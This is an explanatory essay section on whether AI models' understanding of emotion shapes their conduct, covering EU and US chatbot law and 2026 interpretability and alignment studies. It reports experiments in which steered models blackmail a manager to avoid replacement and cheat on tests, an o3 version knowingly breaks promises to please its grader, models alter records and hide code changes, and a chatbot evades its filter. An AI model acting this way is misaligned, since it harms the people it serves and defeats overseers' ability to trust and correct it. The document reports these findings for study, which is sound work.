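Predicted feelings may be safer as a limit on what a system does than as something for it to maximise. For example, a companion app could block any reply to a goodbye that was likely to make the user feel guilty or trapped. Engineers would have to be careful about using the same filter in training, since the booking chatbot learned to get past its filter with subtler tactics. They could keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished system.

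### What the law forbids

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some kinds of manipulation outright. *Article 5* covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if several other conditions are met:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
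- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions exclude much of what this section has described. Keeping someone on an app for another minute is hardly significant harm, though keeping a lonely teenager there every night might be. The undertaker's lie would probably be excluded too, unless he used it to sell the widow something that ruined her financially. A chatbot that learned to manipulate without anyone intending it may also not count as using "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

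A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would not necessarily belong to any of these groups.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use AI to check on camera whether call-centre staff look cheerful. The Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover a system that warns a tired pilot. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

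The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as faces, voices or pulse. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that infers sadness from what someone types, even though words can reveal more than faces. The workplace ban also doesn't protect customers. A funeral home could use a camera to read a widow's emotions, though not those of its own staff, if it complied with other laws such as those on privacy. The Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which brings extra duties for companies.

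The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment removed nothing already in force and added two bans on sexual images. It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition by 16 months, to December 2027.

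Some US states have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a way of detecting when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a plan for handling users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot has to suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither law, as passed in 2025, bans chatbots from begging adults not to leave a conversation.

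## Whether understanding and feeling shape what current models do

Language models can often infer how someone felt from a written story, and in CAREBench they identified negative emotions better than human readers did. But a model could identify people's feelings accurately and still treat them badly. When Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about GPT-4 in 2023, they had little evidence beyond its output. Researchers have since examined the internals of language models, altered them and observed how the models' behaviour changed.

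### Finding emotions inside Claude

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, and told it not to use the word or its synonyms. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They call the result an *emotion vector*.

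Suppose the model had only two internal numbers. If these averaged 5 and 2 in the desperate stories, and 3 and 2 in all the stories, the vector for "desperate" would be (2, 0). The researchers can measure how strongly the vector appears in a new text. They can also *steer* the model by adding some of the vector to its activations, or subtracting some, while it works.

The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because a painkiller has taken away all his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised his dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was equally cheerful in both versions. The model was representing the danger he was in and not just his mood, which is roughly what appraisal theory predicts of an emotion.

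The vectors also respond to what the model is about to write. In tests where the user's mood did not suit the reply, as when a user cheerfully described a reckless investment, activity of the "loving" vector rose just before the model answered. Vector activity at that point predicted the emotion of the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

### What steering changed

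Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to rate higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

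Steering showed that the vectors could cause such preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity half the time would choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

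The team then tested for misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that a manager is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the released version too often recognises it as a test. In another scenario, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution is fast enough. The table shows how often the model misbehaved.

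| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large, but they come from artificial situations and from vectors that the researchers added by hand. Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from desperation to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it.

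How pleasant the emotions were doesn't alone explain the results. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, while reducing the "nervous" vector increased it, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. An engineer who recorded only the pleasantness of the model's emotions would have missed which emotions affected blackmail, just as a pleasantness score doesn't capture the widow's guilt about breaking her promise.

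Steering the model toward kind emotions had bad effects too. In one example, a user says that his paintings predict the future and that he is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions and suggested a way to test his belief. When steered toward the "loving" vector, it told him that he had a "profound gift". Steering away from "loving" made the model blunter, and in general less sycophancy came with more harshness. This supports the view that feelings are a poor guide, at least for a machine that acts on warmth without judgement.

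The model's text didn't always reveal what was influencing it. With the "desperate" vector strengthened, it cheated on the program while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore suggests monitoring the vectors themselves. It also warns that training a model not to express emotions might only teach it to hide them.

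### Modelling an emotion or having one

The vectors seem to come from learning to predict human writing. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a program predicts the next words of a story better if it represents whether the character is desperate or calm. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, since emotion steering worked in all nine models tested, including five trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

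Sonnet 4.5 also had much of its emotional structure before Anthropic trained it as an assistant. Its preferences among the 64 activities were already similar, except that the later training made it less inclined towards harmful ones. That training also made the concepts "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The training therefore seems to have changed the emotion concepts themselves less than it changed when the model uses them.

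This origin makes it hard to distinguish modelling an emotion from having one. The same "desperate" vector is active when the model reads about a desperate character, when a desperate user writes to it, and when it plans blackmail. The team found one set of patterns for the speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since both were much the same when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2".

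Most people can imagine a widow's despair without becoming desperate themselves, but a pattern that Claude uses to understand someone else's despair can also make it act desperately. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head and behaves accordingly. The comparison is helpful, but an actor has feelings of his own offstage, and nobody knows whether Claude has any.

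Unlike human emotions, the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The team looked for a pattern that tracked a speaker's lasting mood. Their best candidate worked on dialogue like its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotion. The model may instead recreate an emotion when needed by looking back at earlier text.

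Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", but they don't claim that it feels anything. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. Sofroniew's team adds that the difference between functional emotions and feelings may not matter for understanding how the model behaves. It matters a great deal for whether anyone could harm the model, which is a separate question from whether the model will harm the widow.

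Others disagree about what the vectors are evidence for. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a way to assess consciousness in AI, describes a reading in which they are evidence only of what models have imitated, but also allows that they may be a working part of whatever the model is during a conversation. Steering experiments can't establish which reading is right. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a "pain" pattern had consistent effects on 25 models, which began to express pain in reply to neutral prompts. But a model that had only learned how people write about pain would presumably do the same.

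### The case against "functional emotions"

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, published in June, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They think Claude's vectors do only part of what emotions do in people. Their objection does not rest on Claude's lack of a body or the possibility that it feels nothing.

Emotions help people interpret situations, and the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar. But people's emotions vary with their appraisals, and a meta-analysis they cite found no consistent pattern of brain activity for each emotion. They therefore see a reliable vector for fear as closer to the meaning of the word "fear" than to being afraid. *Too Categorical to be Human* gives this view some support, since it found that models' patterns of guilt were much more uniform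 than people's. However, averaging the model's responses to 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much those responses vary, so the vector is weak evidence that they are uniform.

Emotions also reorganise how people think. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each step of its computation has a fixed structure. But a fixed structure doesn't seem to rule it out. A language model gives different weights to earlier words depending on the text, so a "desperate" vector could narrow the range of text that influences it. Sofroniew and colleagues did not report measuring this. In some steered conversations the model did come to treat blackmail as its only option, but the researchers added the vector throughout, so we can't tell whether that state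 would have lasted if they had stopped.

Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a model had emotions if its representations produced lasting changes in its attention, processing speed and kinds of response. They note that a frightened crowd can meet this standard even though it doesn't share one body. Their argument is a good reason to be careful with the word "emotion", but it doesn't affect the finding that the vectors influence behaviour.

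The study gives mixed support to the view that a machine must share human feelings to learn human values. It shows that something that works like emotion can strongly affect how a model treats people. But the model picked up desperation and anger from human writing along with warmth, and some of these states made it behave worse. The researchers also never removed all of them, so the study doesn't show that a model without such states would be careless or cruel.

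### Knowing what people want and doing something else

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whose wishes a model follows when it believes that parties want different things. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run meant to make it more capable, with no safety training. In this kind of training, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers, and high scores reinforce whatever the model did.

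To test whether the model was serving people or its grader, the researchers invented conflicts between the two. They trained one copy of o3 on thousands of made-up documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because the model might then have recognised a test.

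Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

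Switching from the right-hand beliefs to the left-hand ones roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The late version broke its promises knowingly. In one example, it recalled that the leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead because it expected the grader to reward a finished task. It was also very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

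This is the best evidence so far that knowing what people want is different from caring about it, and it suggests that training can widen the gap between the two. The researchers saw the same trend with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and even invented European law, while its choices when those three conflicted with each other changed much less.

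Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the results, including that later versions remembered the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for them. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but was less successful with the model trained to please users. The trend was weaker in some programming tests than in others. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results show what training for capability can do by itself, not how often a finished product breaks a promise.

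The experiment concerned people's wishes, not their feelings. But a grader that rewarded coffin sales could presumably have the same effect on a model that could predict exactly how guilty the widow would feel about buying the cheaper coffin.

### Teaching the reasons

Training can also bring a model's behaviour closer to what it knows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. It misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

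The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also reasoned openly about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning seems to have made most of the difference.

The most striking result came from training on examples in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a user with a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal. The AI itself faced no temptation in these examples, but training on them cut the model's own misbehaviour to about 1%. Reaching that level with examples that resembled the tests took about 28 times as much data. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for bad behaviour.

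Claude Sonnet 4 had written this advice. It drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the team left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. So the model could already give good ethical advice when reminded of the principles, but it still resorted to blackmail when it was under pressure itself. In its reasoning before blackmailing people, it sometimes acknowledged that the plan "could be considered blackmail".

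These results support parts of two views. Sonnet 4's knowledge of ethics did not keep it from misbehaving, as people who separate knowing from caring would expect. But once the model had that knowledge, a fairly small amount of training brought its behaviour much closer to what it knew. Carlsmith predicted something like this when he argued that concepts learned early are more likely to shape a model's motives. The result is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to start from a model's knowledge of feelings, although the training taught ethical reasoning, not the prediction of feelings.

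Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Many of the stories described a character's inner life, including how it stayed calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether those descriptions mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked, so the result doesn't clearly support giving machines feelings.

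They found that even after such training, the models gave different answers when asked what *Claude* believes and what *they themselves* believe, as if some of the constitution were still information about somebody else. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never misbehaved in the original tests.

Good results on these tests don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe leading models altering records and hiding changes to code in simulated workplaces. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating, the kind of pressure Højmark and colleagues studied. Nobody has reported running the promise test on a model trained with the advice, so such a model might behave well because it expects a high score for it.

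### Whether it helps to see the world as people do

A machine might learn human values more easily if it already grouped actions as people do. As described earlier, Wynn and colleagues found that programs with more human-like judgements of similarity learned people's ratings faster. In a further test, the programs learned from 25 actions and then had to choose among 25 new ones with no feedback. Those with more human-like judgements did better on nearly all of the ten values.

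The exception was how difficult an action would be. Human-like judgements didn't measurably help there, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing the task. The same problem would arise with the widow, whose reaction to the football song depends on a promise that other mourners never made. Wynn and colleagues also rewarded programs for choosing actions with long descriptions, and human-like judgements were not the best basis for learning to do that. So such judgements help with learning things that people broadly share.

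This supports the hope that understanding people makes their values easier to learn. It isn't evidence that understanding makes a machine care, because the researchers rewarded the programs for choosing well. If they had rewarded the actions people rated worst, the same human-like judgements should have helped the programs learn to choose those instead.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on single values from Claude's constitution and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. If a model sides with kindness in 60% of the dilemmas that involve it, and in 80% after training on honesty, the effect of honesty on kindness is 0.5, because the training has closed half of the gap to 100%.

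They then tried to predict these effects before training. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless (a correlation of 0.05). The best methods compared a model's internal activity when it applied each value in an example, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. So two values can have similar descriptions and still affect a model differently, and how the model represents a value in use predicts those effects better than how people define it. But even the best methods left most of the variation unexplained, and the researchers didn't test whether the better representations were more human-like.

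These side effects matter to anyone trying to make machines more caring. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give bad advice. That fits what happened when Sofroniew and colleagues added the "loving" vector.

### An experiment to separate the views

Each of these studies changed something different, so none of them shows whether knowledge, emotion-like reactions or a learned goal does most to make a model treat people well. Researchers could compare all three in one experiment.

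They could start with a model that advises a funeral home's customers. Using the method of Højmark and colleagues, they would teach it that its grader rewards selling expensive coffins, while families want honest advice. They would then measure how often it misleads people, and make three changes to separate copies:

- Train one copy to predict mourners' feelings more accurately, with no reward for kindness.
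- Train another on the reasons for treating mourners honestly, as Kutasov and colleagues did with ethical advice.
- Give a third the same training in reasons, but subtract the vectors for compassion and similar emotions while it writes its replies.

The first copy would test, as suggested earlier, whether knowing is separate from caring. If training in reasons helped only while the compassion vectors were intact, that would support the view that a machine needs something like human feeling. If the third copy stayed as honest as the second, a machine could apparently learn to serve people without such reactions.

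The third copy would need two checks. First, it should still predict the widow's feelings as well as the second copy does. Otherwise, the researchers would have removed knowledge along with compassion. Separating the two may be difficult, because the patterns Claude uses for another speaker's emotions also seem to include how the model might react to them. Second, subtracting a random pattern of the same size instead should have little effect. Otherwise, the damage might have nothing to do with compassion.

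The experiment should include some customers who want something that will hurt them, to test whether feelings are the right thing to serve. A copy that served the widow's feelings would steer her towards the quiet hymn, while one that served her considered values would help her arrange the football song. The experiment couldn't show whether any of the copies felt something while giving advice, because a model that only represented compassion might give the same advice.
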